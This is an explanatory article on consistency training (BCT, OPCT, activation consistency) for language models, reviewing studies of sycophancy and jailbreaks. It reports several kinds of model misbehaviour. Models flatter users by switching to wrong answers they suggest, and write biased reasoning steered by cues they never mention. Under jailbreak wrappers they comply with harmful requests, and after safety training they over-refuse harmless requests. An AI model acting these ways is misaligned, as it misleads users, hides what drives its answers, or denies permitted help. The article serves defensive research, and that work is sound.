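# Training language models to be consistent, and whether consistency remains evidence of good behaviour

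## What does it mean to train a model to be consistent?

Consistency training is a group of methods for training a language model to behave the same way when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers have used it mainly to train models not to agree with mistaken users or give dangerous help when someone disguises the request. Unlike most training, it does not need anyone to supply the right answer. The developer specifies only how two answers should be related, and the training targets usually come from the model.

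Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave small open models multiple-choice science questions with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. In one example, the model correctly picks (D), helium, when the prompt contains only the question, but picks (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The researchers kept only questions on which the model switched, because they wanted to study the mechanism behind the switch, so the example does not show how common the fault is.

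The added sentence is a *cue*, a part of the prompt that should not change the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls the request without the cue the *clean prompt* and the request with it the *wrapped prompt*. A model that responds to both in the same way shows *invariance* to the cue. *Sycophancy* is a shift in the answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, as in the helium case. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that wraps a harmful request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model refuses a plain request for help with a bomb, then complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Irpan and colleagues treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as one kind of failure, in which the model responds well to the clean prompt and badly to the wrapped one. The aim of training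 is therefore to make the model respond to the wrapped prompt as it already does to the clean one.

Whether a cue should matter is a human judgement that depends on the request. For example, a user's opinion is irrelevant when the model answers a factual question about gases, but relevant when it recommends a film.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether either answer to the helium question is right. But they can see that one prompt produced helium and the other hydrogen, and since the question has only one right answer, they can tell that at least one of the two is wrong.

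Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this observation to test systems whose individual decisions people can't grade. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, a tester can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, without knowing which. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who is winning. In 0.6% of these positions, doing so changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

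Software engineers met the same difficulty decades earlier. A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to judge whether a program's output is correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard name, the *oracle problem*, for cases where the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or would take too many resources to obtain. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the classic remedy in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way links. It is hard to check that a route is the shortest, but a tester can easily run the program again from the destination to the start. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

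Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives about the simplest example possible: the square of a number must equal the square of its negative. These rules are attractive because a tester only has to write the rule once, and a computer can then generate as many test pairs as needed.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

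R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two inputs to the program f are related by R_in, their outputs must be related by R_out. For a cue, R_in is "x₂ is x₁ with the cue added" and R_out is "the two answers are the same". Consistency relations for language models all have this form. The simplest is invariance, where the answer must stay the same, as in the cue example. Others require the answer to change in a particular way, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call equivariance in *Position*. If an examiner changes helium's label from (D) to (B), a model that answered (D) before should now answer (B).

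One of the method's two weak points is that the rule itself may be wrong for the case being tested. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) and found violations in 18% of them on average. When they checked 937 of the violations by hand, only around 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the imprecision of language. For instance, a paraphrase might change the meaning of a question, so that the answer should have changed too. The models are old and the 18% may well be out of date, but the false alarms had more to do with the rules than with the models.

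The other weak point is that matching answers prove very little. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no inconsistency does not show that a model makes no errors. For example, a model that answers "hydrogen" both times passes the consistency check even if that answer is wrong.

### How often current models fail

Some recent models show almost no sycophancy on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) uses three basic probes, which test whether a model mirrors the user's opinion, retracts a correct answer when the user objects, or accepts a false premise. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. The paper interprets this as a sign that the probes are now too easy to distinguish between current models, and harder tests from the same year support that interpretation.

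The closest match to the helium example is an experiment by Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, first plain and then with a sentence attributing a particular wrong option to some source. They measured how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the added sentence. Across four kinds of source, the rate ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.4 to 27.5% for Qwen3-32B. Overall, models switched 41.1% of the time when the sentence said "a subject expert chose" the option, and 12.5% of the time when it attributed the option to "most people".

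These figures measure something close to sycophancy, because the cue named a third party and never gave the user's own view. The experimenters also asked for only a letter as the answer and switched off extended reasoning where they could. They did not measure how often a model switches to the same option after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest rates may be partly noise, though the 41% is too large for that explanation.

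Suggesting a wrong answer to a model lowers its performance more when the suggestion comes with a plausible argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. Two of them lowered performance by 11% and 7% in relative terms, while the third, which included a mistaken solution produced by another model, lowered it by 34%.

Persistent arguing can also lead a model to assert a mistaken user's claim. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. The questions either contained a false assumption or rested on a stereotype. Four commercial models asserted the user's claim within five turns in 0% to 51% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of question, and within 25 turns in 20% to 97%. For the false-assumption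 questions, these totals include a few questions (2 to 8 in 100) on which the model never stated the correct position in the first place, but these account for only a small part of the effect.

There is little sign of improvement across the market either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models the same 30 decision problems, each in two versions with the user leaning in opposite directions, and counted the arguments each model gave for and against the user's leaning. On average, every model favoured the user's side, including the leading models as of September 2026. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Since most of these decisions have no single right answer, the count measures slant in the advice rather than error.

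In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to jailbreaks. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside eleven known kinds of jailbreak. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. That would be a failure of invariance in the other direction. Closed flagship models differ as much. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in July 2026 many jailbreaks that worked across a whole domain of dangerous requests for two of these models, and none for two others.

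### The training objective

Testers use a consistency relation to find faults. Training uses the same relation to remove them, by turning the size of the violation into a quantity that the training process pushes down. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula, which in slightly altered notation reads:

Loss = E[ dist( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

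Here x is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two perturbations of it, one of which may leave it unchanged. The function f extracts the property of the model's response being compared, dist measures how much that property differs between two responses, and E is the average over prompts and perturbations. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average difference.

Applying the formula requires three choices. The *perturbation* determines which differences should not affect the model. It can be a user's guess or a roleplay frame, but Africa and Mani also include requests for a different answer format and different procedures for sampling a response to the same prompt. The *thing compared* can be the final answer, the full text of the response, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while producing a response. The *distance* must suit the thing compared.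 For final answers, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not, and for activations, it is the squared difference between them.

These choices affect whether a model counts as consistent. If it answers (D) to both versions of a question but explains itself differently, its final answers are consistent but its full responses are not. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method with the longest record, works on full responses. It fine-tunes the model to give the wrapped prompt the same response it gave the clean prompt.

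Training models to be consistent predates chatbots. Irpan and colleagues trace it to two earlier kinds of work. In *consistency regularisation*, researchers trained a classifier to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. In other work, vision networks learned to produce similar activations for an image and its rotation. The correct labels mostly existed in these cases and were just expensive to collect.

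Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary training misses sycophancy because it scores one response at a time. Each reply can look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares two replies to differently framed versions of the same request. This is a good argument for looking at pairs, but it doesn't establish how much a model improves when its answers agree. For questions with one right answer, we can work that out with simple arithmetic.

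### How disagreement bounds error

Let e(clean) be the share of questions a model gets wrong on clean prompts, and e(wrapped) the share it gets wrong on wrapped prompts. Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of questions on which the two answers differ. If we compare only final answers, and set the distance to 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, then d equals the loss in the formula above.

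Consider any question that the model gets wrong on the wrapped prompt. Either its clean answer was wrong as well, and the question already counts towards e(clean), or its clean answer was right, in which case the two answers differ and the question counts towards d. There is no other possibility, so errors on wrapped prompts have a ceiling:

e(wrapped) ≤ e(clean) + d

Now consider any question on which the two answers differ. They cannot both be right, so the question adds at least one error to the total. This puts a floor under the errors:

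e(clean) + e(wrapped) ≥ d

The ceiling is the reason to train for consistency. If training lowers d and leaves the clean answers unchanged, it reduces how far errors on wrapped prompts can exceed errors on clean prompts. The floor makes consistency useful as a test, because a tester can measure d without an answer key.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong on the clean prompts. A cue then turns 30 of its 80 right answers into wrong ones and leaves the other answers unchanged. Disagreement is 30%, and the error rate rises from 20% on the clean prompts to 50% on the wrapped ones. The cue has flipped 37.5% of the right answers, which is plausible given that Ravikiran and Vohra measured 41.1% for the "expert" wording.

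A tester without the answer key sees only the 30% disagreement. From that, the tester can conclude that the two error rates add up to at least 30 points, so at least one of them is 15% or more. The actual sum is 70 points. The other 40 come from the 20 questions that the model gets wrong in the same way both times, each counted twice. Comparing the two answers cannot reveal these errors. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) shows that, for questions with two options, the share of questions that both classifiers in a pair get wrong, averaged over pairs, equals the average error minus half the average disagreement. Here that is 35% − 15% = 20%.

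Training can bring disagreement to zero in more than one way:

| Situation | Disagreement | Clean errors | Wrapped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrapped answers move to match the clean ones | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Clean answers move to match the wrapped ones | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The model always answers "A" | 0% | 75% | 75% |

(The last row assumes four options, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters.)

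Developers want the outcome in the second row, where the model makes 30 fewer errors per 100 wrapped prompts. This is a large gain, but it is also the most this method can achieve. The 20 errors on clean prompts remain because the objective does nothing to correct them. Training against jailbreaks has the same limit if an unsafe response counts as an error. If the eight models tested by Maple and colleagues had behaved under attack exactly as they did on plain requests, 11.08% of their responses would still have been unsafe.

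When d is zero, the floor becomes e(clean) + e(wrapped) ≥ 0, which is true of every model. A tester who has only the disagreement rate cannot tell the last three rows apart, so it is doubtful whether consistency remains evidence about a model once developers have trained on it.

The formula is symmetric between the two prompts, so it does not favour the second row over the others and is equally satisfied when the clean answers get worse. Developers have to break the symmetry themselves. Irpan and colleagues do this by recording the model's clean behaviour before training and using it as a fixed target, so that the objective can be met only by changing the behaviour on wrapped prompts. To guard more generally against trivial solutions, such as always answering "A", Pres and colleagues recommend training at the same time on an ordinary objective that scores single responses, either against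 known answers or by how closely the model stays to a reference copy of itself.

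## How is a model trained to repeat the answer it gives without the cue?

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes four steps, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues illustrate with a sum in a blog post about their paper:

1. Take a clean prompt: "What is 2+2?"
2. Let the model answer it. The model writes "4".
3. Add a cue to make the wrapped prompt: "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"
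4. Fine-tune the model to answer "4" to the wrapped prompt.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. BCT raises the probabilities of the tokens in the recorded response by minimising a quantity called *cross-entropy*:

Loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

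Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response the model gave to the clean prompt before training, and p is the probability the model now assigns to each of them. If the cue has pushed the probability of "4" down to 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if the probability were 90%.

All supervised fine-tuning uses this loss. BCT differs only in where the responses come from. Irpan and colleagues count the procedure as consistency training only if the model generated the responses itself.

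The training target includes the reasoning and wording as well as the answer. Rate matching consistency training (RMCT), from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), only equalises how often an outcome occurs and does not constrain the rest of the response.

### Biased reasoning in GPT-3.5

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* to address a problem with *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A cue can change the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model almost never mentions the cue. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills leave fewer nutrients for plants, and chose option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it reasoned that oil breaks down and leaves plants with more nutrients. Someone who saw only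 the second response would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had produced the argument.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 prompt-response pairs with only one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user. They varied the wording and position of the suggestion and picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model might have learned to avoid them rather than ignore them. The researchers also added 10,000 general instruction-following examples, with responses from the same model, to preserve its other skills. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on its own responses to prompts without cues, to measure how much of the improvement came from further training alone.

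They then tested nine kinds of cue on questions from datasets that they had not used in training. Their measure is the *biased reasoning rate*. This is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when the cue points to it, minus how often it picks that option without the cue, so it leaves out mistakes that the model would have made anyway. (For "Are you sure?" and for the order of the options, it is simply how often the answer changes.)

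| Cue | Before (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A symbol that marked right answers in the examples marks a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
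| Examples of bets in which the outcome always matched the right decision | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| **Average of the eight untrained cues** | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT cut biased reasoning by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the other eight. The control model, trained without any cues, also showed a 12% cut on those eight, so only part of BCT's effect on them came from training with a cue. Compared with the control, BCT cut biased reasoning on the untrained cues by a little under 30%. The training therefore still transferred to cues such as the misleading symbol, which has little in common with a user's opinion.

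The transfer has clear limits. BCT hardly helped when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong option. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas the other cues only draw it towards an option. BCT also did not reduce the effect of the order of the options. This is less surprising, because the options have to come in some order, so there is no clean version of the prompt and no added text for the model to learn to ignore. It did not make answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of a question either. Transfer also depended on varied wording in training. When training used only one version of the user's suggestion, the average reduction in the effect of untrained cues fell from 37% to 20%.

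More recent results on transfer are less encouraging. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small open models and again found weaker effects on untrained cues than on trained ones. BCT on Llama 3.1 8B had almost no effect on untrained cues.

Chua and colleagues also looked at how convincing the biased reasoning was. They call reasoning *coherent* if it doesn't contradict itself and supports its answer, even if its premises are false. For instance, GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock of capital goods would do more for economic growth than investment tax credits, because businesses might be replacing old equipment with better technology. The researchers reviewed 971 responses to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and rated the biased ones without knowing which model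 had written them. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2% of all responses before training, 15.1% after BCT and 21.9% in the control, so nearly half of the drop came from further training alone.

This kind of reasoning is the hardest to remove by other means. A person who grades responses on a difficult subject may well reward a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and training on those grades would then encourage more such arguments. BCT avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to grade the argument.

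The training cost GPT-3.5 little. Its accuracy on clean prompts went from 62.9% to 61.5%, with the control at 61.1%.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in Google's models

In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied BCT to newer models and to jailbreaks. They used four open models (Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, each in a small and a 27-billion-parameter version) and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off.

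The researchers compared BCT with two alternatives. The first, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and makes one more likely relative to the other. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the other. This makes DPO close to BCT, but DPO also pushes the model away from its current answer to the wrapped prompt. The second alternative was ordinary fine-tuning on old responses from a different model.

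For sycophancy, the researchers used the same training data as Chua and colleagues and tested the models on MMLU. BCT lowered the rate at which all five models picked the user's wrong answer, from 32.2% to 20.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 14.0% to 10.8% for Gemini, which had the least room to improve. These rates include questions on which the model would have picked that answer without any suggestion, so the effect on sycophancy itself is larger than the figures suggest. Accuracy on clean MMLU questions changed little, by between −1.2 and +1.8 percentage points. DPO was less predictable. It beat BCT on the smallest model but did worse on the other four, and it nearly doubled Gemini's rate to 27.0%.

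For jailbreaks, the researchers collected each model's responses to harmful requests in clean and wrapped form. They kept a pair only if the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. Without this filter, BCT would also teach the model to repeat its unsafe answers. The filter reintroduces some human judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a safe response.

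The next table shows the results for three of the models. Attack success is how often the model answered jailbroken requests from ClearHarm, a set of plainly dangerous requests. The other measure is how often it answered requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that resemble jailbreaks but are harmless.

| Model | Measure | Untrained (%) | BCT (%) | DPO (%) | Old responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
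| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success | 67.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.1 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Attack success | 76.4 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 97.1 | 89.4 | 76.2 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Attack success | 88.8 | 33.7 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 81.9 |

BCT stopped almost all of these attacks on Gemini, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. Both sets are small (105 and 86 requests). They also don't resemble ordinary use, so a typical user would see far fewer wrong refusals.

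Irpan and colleagues give two reasons to think that developers could reduce the loss of helpfulness. First, they chose among training runs using a rule that favoured large safety gains, and some other BCT runs on Gemini lost less helpfulness but improved safety less. Second, they left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into safety training. They expect that adding these would fix the problem, but they did not test it, so it is unclear whether the model learned to recognise harm or only text that looks like a jailbreak. Training the model to match internal activations instead of text (ACT) reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT and caused fewer wrong refusals, but it stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

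Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, later trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks only. Biased reasoning caused by sycophancy fell by 58%, but attack success on ClearHarm barely changed, going from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model, so BCT's effect on jailbreaks probably depends heavily on the training data and settings. Gautam and colleagues also used BCT to keep the model calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. This worked, but it raised attack success from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

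### Do the responses have to be new?

Developers could train against sycophancy or jailbreaks by reusing a dataset of good responses from an earlier project, but Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such data can become outdated.

*Specification staleness* occurs when a dataset's responses follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. Suppose a company decides that its model should refuse more straightforwardly. Its old dataset is full of refusals in the previous style, and training on them would bring that style back. With BCT, the company only has to change how the model refuses plain requests and run the procedure again, which carries the new style over to the wrapped prompts. This advantage follows from the design of the method, and no experiment tested it. It mainly saves labour, since the company could also regenerate its old dataset.

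*Capability staleness* occurs when the responses come from a weaker model and training on them makes the newer model worse. The evidence for this is mixed. In the sycophancy experiments, training on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, but the older model's weakness may not be the cause. Gemma 2 2B lost 8 points from the same data, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably the stronger model, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lost nothing. Training on an unfamiliar style of answer could also do damage, and Irpan and colleagues do not determine whether style or weakness matters.

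In the jailbreak experiments, the old responses came from the previous generation of models in the same family, and training on them was not clearly worse than BCT. It left Gemini more open to attack than BCT did but preserved more of its helpfulness. It left the two Gemma 3 models less open to attack but preserved less of their helpfulness. Models trained on old responses scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than models trained with BCT. These results suggest that a developer with good responses from an older model would lose little general ability by using them.

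### Training on responses to the wrapped prompt

BCT's recorded responses are new when training begins, but they stay the same while the model changes. They are also responses to a different prompt from the one that the model sees in training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model learns from what it currently writes when it sees the cue. ("On-policy" is the standard term for training on a model's own current behaviour.)

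OPCT starts with two copies of the model. The *teacher* stays frozen, and the *student* changes. At each step, the student writes several responses to the wrapped prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Every token then gets a score:

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

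A positive score means that the token is more likely with the cue than without it, and training makes such tokens less likely. In the helium question, suppose the user suggests (B) and the student answers "(B)", with a probability of 60%. The teacher, without the suggestion in its prompt, gives "(B)" a probability of only 3%. The score is log 0.6 − log 0.03, or about 3, so training makes this answer less likely. If the student instead answers "(D)", with a probability of 35% against the teacher's 95%, the score is about −1, and training makes that answer more likely. These probabilities are made up.

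Averaged over the student's responses, these scores add up to the *reverse KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, so if training succeeds completely, the student responds to wrapped prompts exactly as the original model responds to clean ones. BCT has the same goal, but the model learns from different text during training.

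That difference could affect how well the training generalises. Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to open with an agreeable sentence. BCT's recorded response is a refusal from the first word, so BCT never teaches the model what to do after a bad start. In OPCT the bad start is part of the training text, and the teacher scores everything that follows it.

Independent evidence also suggests that on-policy training does less damage to a model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared several training methods and found that on-policy ones reached the same performance on a new task while moving the model less far from its starting point. The size of that movement predicted how much the model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested a method close to BCT's, in which the starting model generates all the training data in advance, and found that this was not enough to prevent forgetting,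 but that generating new data at every pass through the training set could be. Both results concern what a model retains, so they are weak evidence about whether it will resist new kinds of jailbreak.

Scoring the student's own text has drawbacks too. When a response begins badly, the teacher's scores are conditioned on that beginning, so it may assign a high probability to a harmful continuation. *EOPSA* (2026), which develops a related method for reasoning models, describes how the teacher's guidance collapses towards the end of such responses. According to *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher that is given a set of safety principles tends towards short, cautious responses. OPCT's teacher is given no such principles when training against jailbreaks, but it usually refuses plain harmful requests, so a student that learns from it could also become overcautious. *Reducing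 the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) guards against this by also training on harmless requests, for which the teacher is given an instruction to be helpful.

The teacher's prompt can be the longer one. Han and colleagues also gave the teacher a relevant safety fact that the student did not see, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The student learned to raise such dangers without a reminder, for example when someone asked for a toddler's snack recipe. On subjects absent from training, OPCT outperformed fine-tuning on recorded responses for two of three models and matched it for the third.

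### How OPCT compares with BCT

Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on three open models (Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b), using MMLU questions where the user promoted a wrong answer. On average, the models picked that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Every model's rate was lowest after OPCT.

Most of the remaining 8.1% is ordinary error. Subtracting how often the models picked the same option without the user's suggestion leaves an average of 9.7% before training, 5.5% after BCT and 2.4% after OPCT. After OPCT, the models' answers to the clean and wrapped prompts still differed 10% to 13% of the time, so the answers often changed in ways that had little to do with the user's suggestion.

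The comparison was not quite even, because OPCT trained on four responses per prompt and BCT on one. OPCT was also much slower, taking about 48 hours to train three models, while six fine-tuning runs took about two and a half hours.

The two methods did equally well against jailbreaks that were fixed in advance. Between 32% and 38% of these attacks succeeded on the untrained models, and at most 4% succeeded after either kind of training. The researchers then ran *adaptive* attacks, in which a separate model learned to defeat each trained model. This test is harder, and it is more realistic because real attackers change their approach when it fails. Averaged over three models, the attacks succeeded on 97% of harmful requests without a defence, 5% after BCT and almost none after OPCT. The difference came from the two Qwen3 models, where 12% and 4% of attacks succeeded after BCT, compared with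 0% and 1% after OPCT.

These figures come from the paper's results section, and other parts of the paper contradict them. According to the abstract, BCT withstood 87% of the adaptive attacks, but according to the introduction, 87% of them succeeded. An appendix lists success rates of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0% for the three models, which is close to the abstract but not to the results section. The introduction's figure is probably a mistake, since it is the only one in which BCT fails against most attacks. OPCT leads on the Qwen3 models in every version of the figures, but by an uncertain margin. With only 83 test requests, a gap between 4% and 1% amounts to two or three requests.

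On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, few if any attacks succeeded after training with either method. But BCT's result means little, because the training had severely damaged the model. The table shows scores on three tests of general ability after jailbreak training: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | BCT (%) | OPCT (%) |
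|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

A model that used to solve most mathematics problems and now solves only 7% of them is unlikely to give competent help with anything, including a harmful request. OPCT did far less damage to gpt-oss-20b, but the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title understates the losses. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on two of the three tests, and all three models became worse at following instructions.

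BCT's collapse is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues found only small changes in general ability, and Gautam and colleagues measured almost none on five newer open models. The training settings probably explain much of the difference. In the jailbreak experiments of Han and colleagues, BCT used ten times OPCT's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. It also trained on responses to the same 100 harmful requests up to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained on their data once. Chua and colleagues made half of their training data general instructions to prevent this kind of loss of ability.

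Overtraining can't be the whole explanation, though. In the sycophancy experiments, BCT used a fifth of that learning rate and a single pass, and it still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by between 15 and 35 points. With OPCT, the scores stayed within about 7 points of the untrained model's.

Han and colleagues recommend OPCT as the default method. Their results support this for sycophancy, if a developer has the extra computing power it needs. The case is weaker for jailbreaks because no one has yet compared OPCT with a carefully tuned version of BCT. They also did not test OPCT against DPO, which matched or beat BCT at stopping jailbreaks on several of Google's models but made them refuse more harmless requests.

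## Can consistency be trained inside the network instead?

BCT and OPCT both train a model on text, so the model could learn to write the right words after a cue while still processing the cue as before. Irpan and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), which works on the network's internal state. They describe BCT as teaching the model what to say and ACT as teaching it how to think. The hope is that a model whose internal state barely changes in response to the cue will also behave well in situations it wasn't trained on.

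### Copying activations between prompts

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the latest token into probabilities for the next one. The numbers at a given layer are called *residual-stream activations*. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

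Suppose a user writes "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" By the end of the question, the model's activations may carry information about the expert. *Activation patching* tests whether this information changes the answer. Researchers record the activations on the clean prompt, "What is 2+2?", then run the model on the wrapped prompt, which includes the sentence about the expert, and replace its activations with the recorded ones.

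Irpan and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B before they built a training method. They gave it MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided that answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% when they patched one intermediate layer, and 86% when they patched every layer at every position in the prompt.

That 86% is probably close to the maximum. The model gets 39% of plain MMLU questions wrong, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time even without a suggestion. Patching every layer removed nearly all of the sycophancy, as expected, since this nearly deletes the suggestion from the prompt. Developers can't use patching as a defence because they rarely have a clean version of what a user typed. But the pilot suggests how much a model could gain if training made its activations match perfectly.

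### Training the model to reach the clean state

ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is an average over layers l and token positions t:

Loss = E[ ‖ h(wrapped)ₗ,ₜ − h₀(clean)ₗ,ₜ ‖² ]

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, and h₀ for those of a frozen copy from before training. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of activations. ACT's loss involves only prompts, so the model doesn't have to write any responses to train on.

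The positions t cover only the text that ends both prompts. In the example, this is "What is 2+2?" and the formatting tokens after it. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions, training became unstable. Matching the shared ending makes sense because its tokens come after the cue, so the cue can influence their activations. But if a jailbreak adds text at the end of the prompt, the two versions may share only a few formatting tokens, which leaves fewer positions for ACT to match.

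On Gemma 2 2B, ACT raised the rate of avoiding the user's answer to 64%, an improvement only about 40% as large as the one from patching. Training reduces the distance between activations but does not eliminate it, and it does not target the earlier part of the prompt. BCT reached 62% on the same model, and the two methods were within 2.5 percentage points of each other on all four open models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT reduced the rate of picking the user's wrong answer only from 14.0% to 13.3%, a smaller drop than BCT achieved.

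Jailbreaks separated the methods more clearly. These are the results for Gemini, averaged over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

| Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
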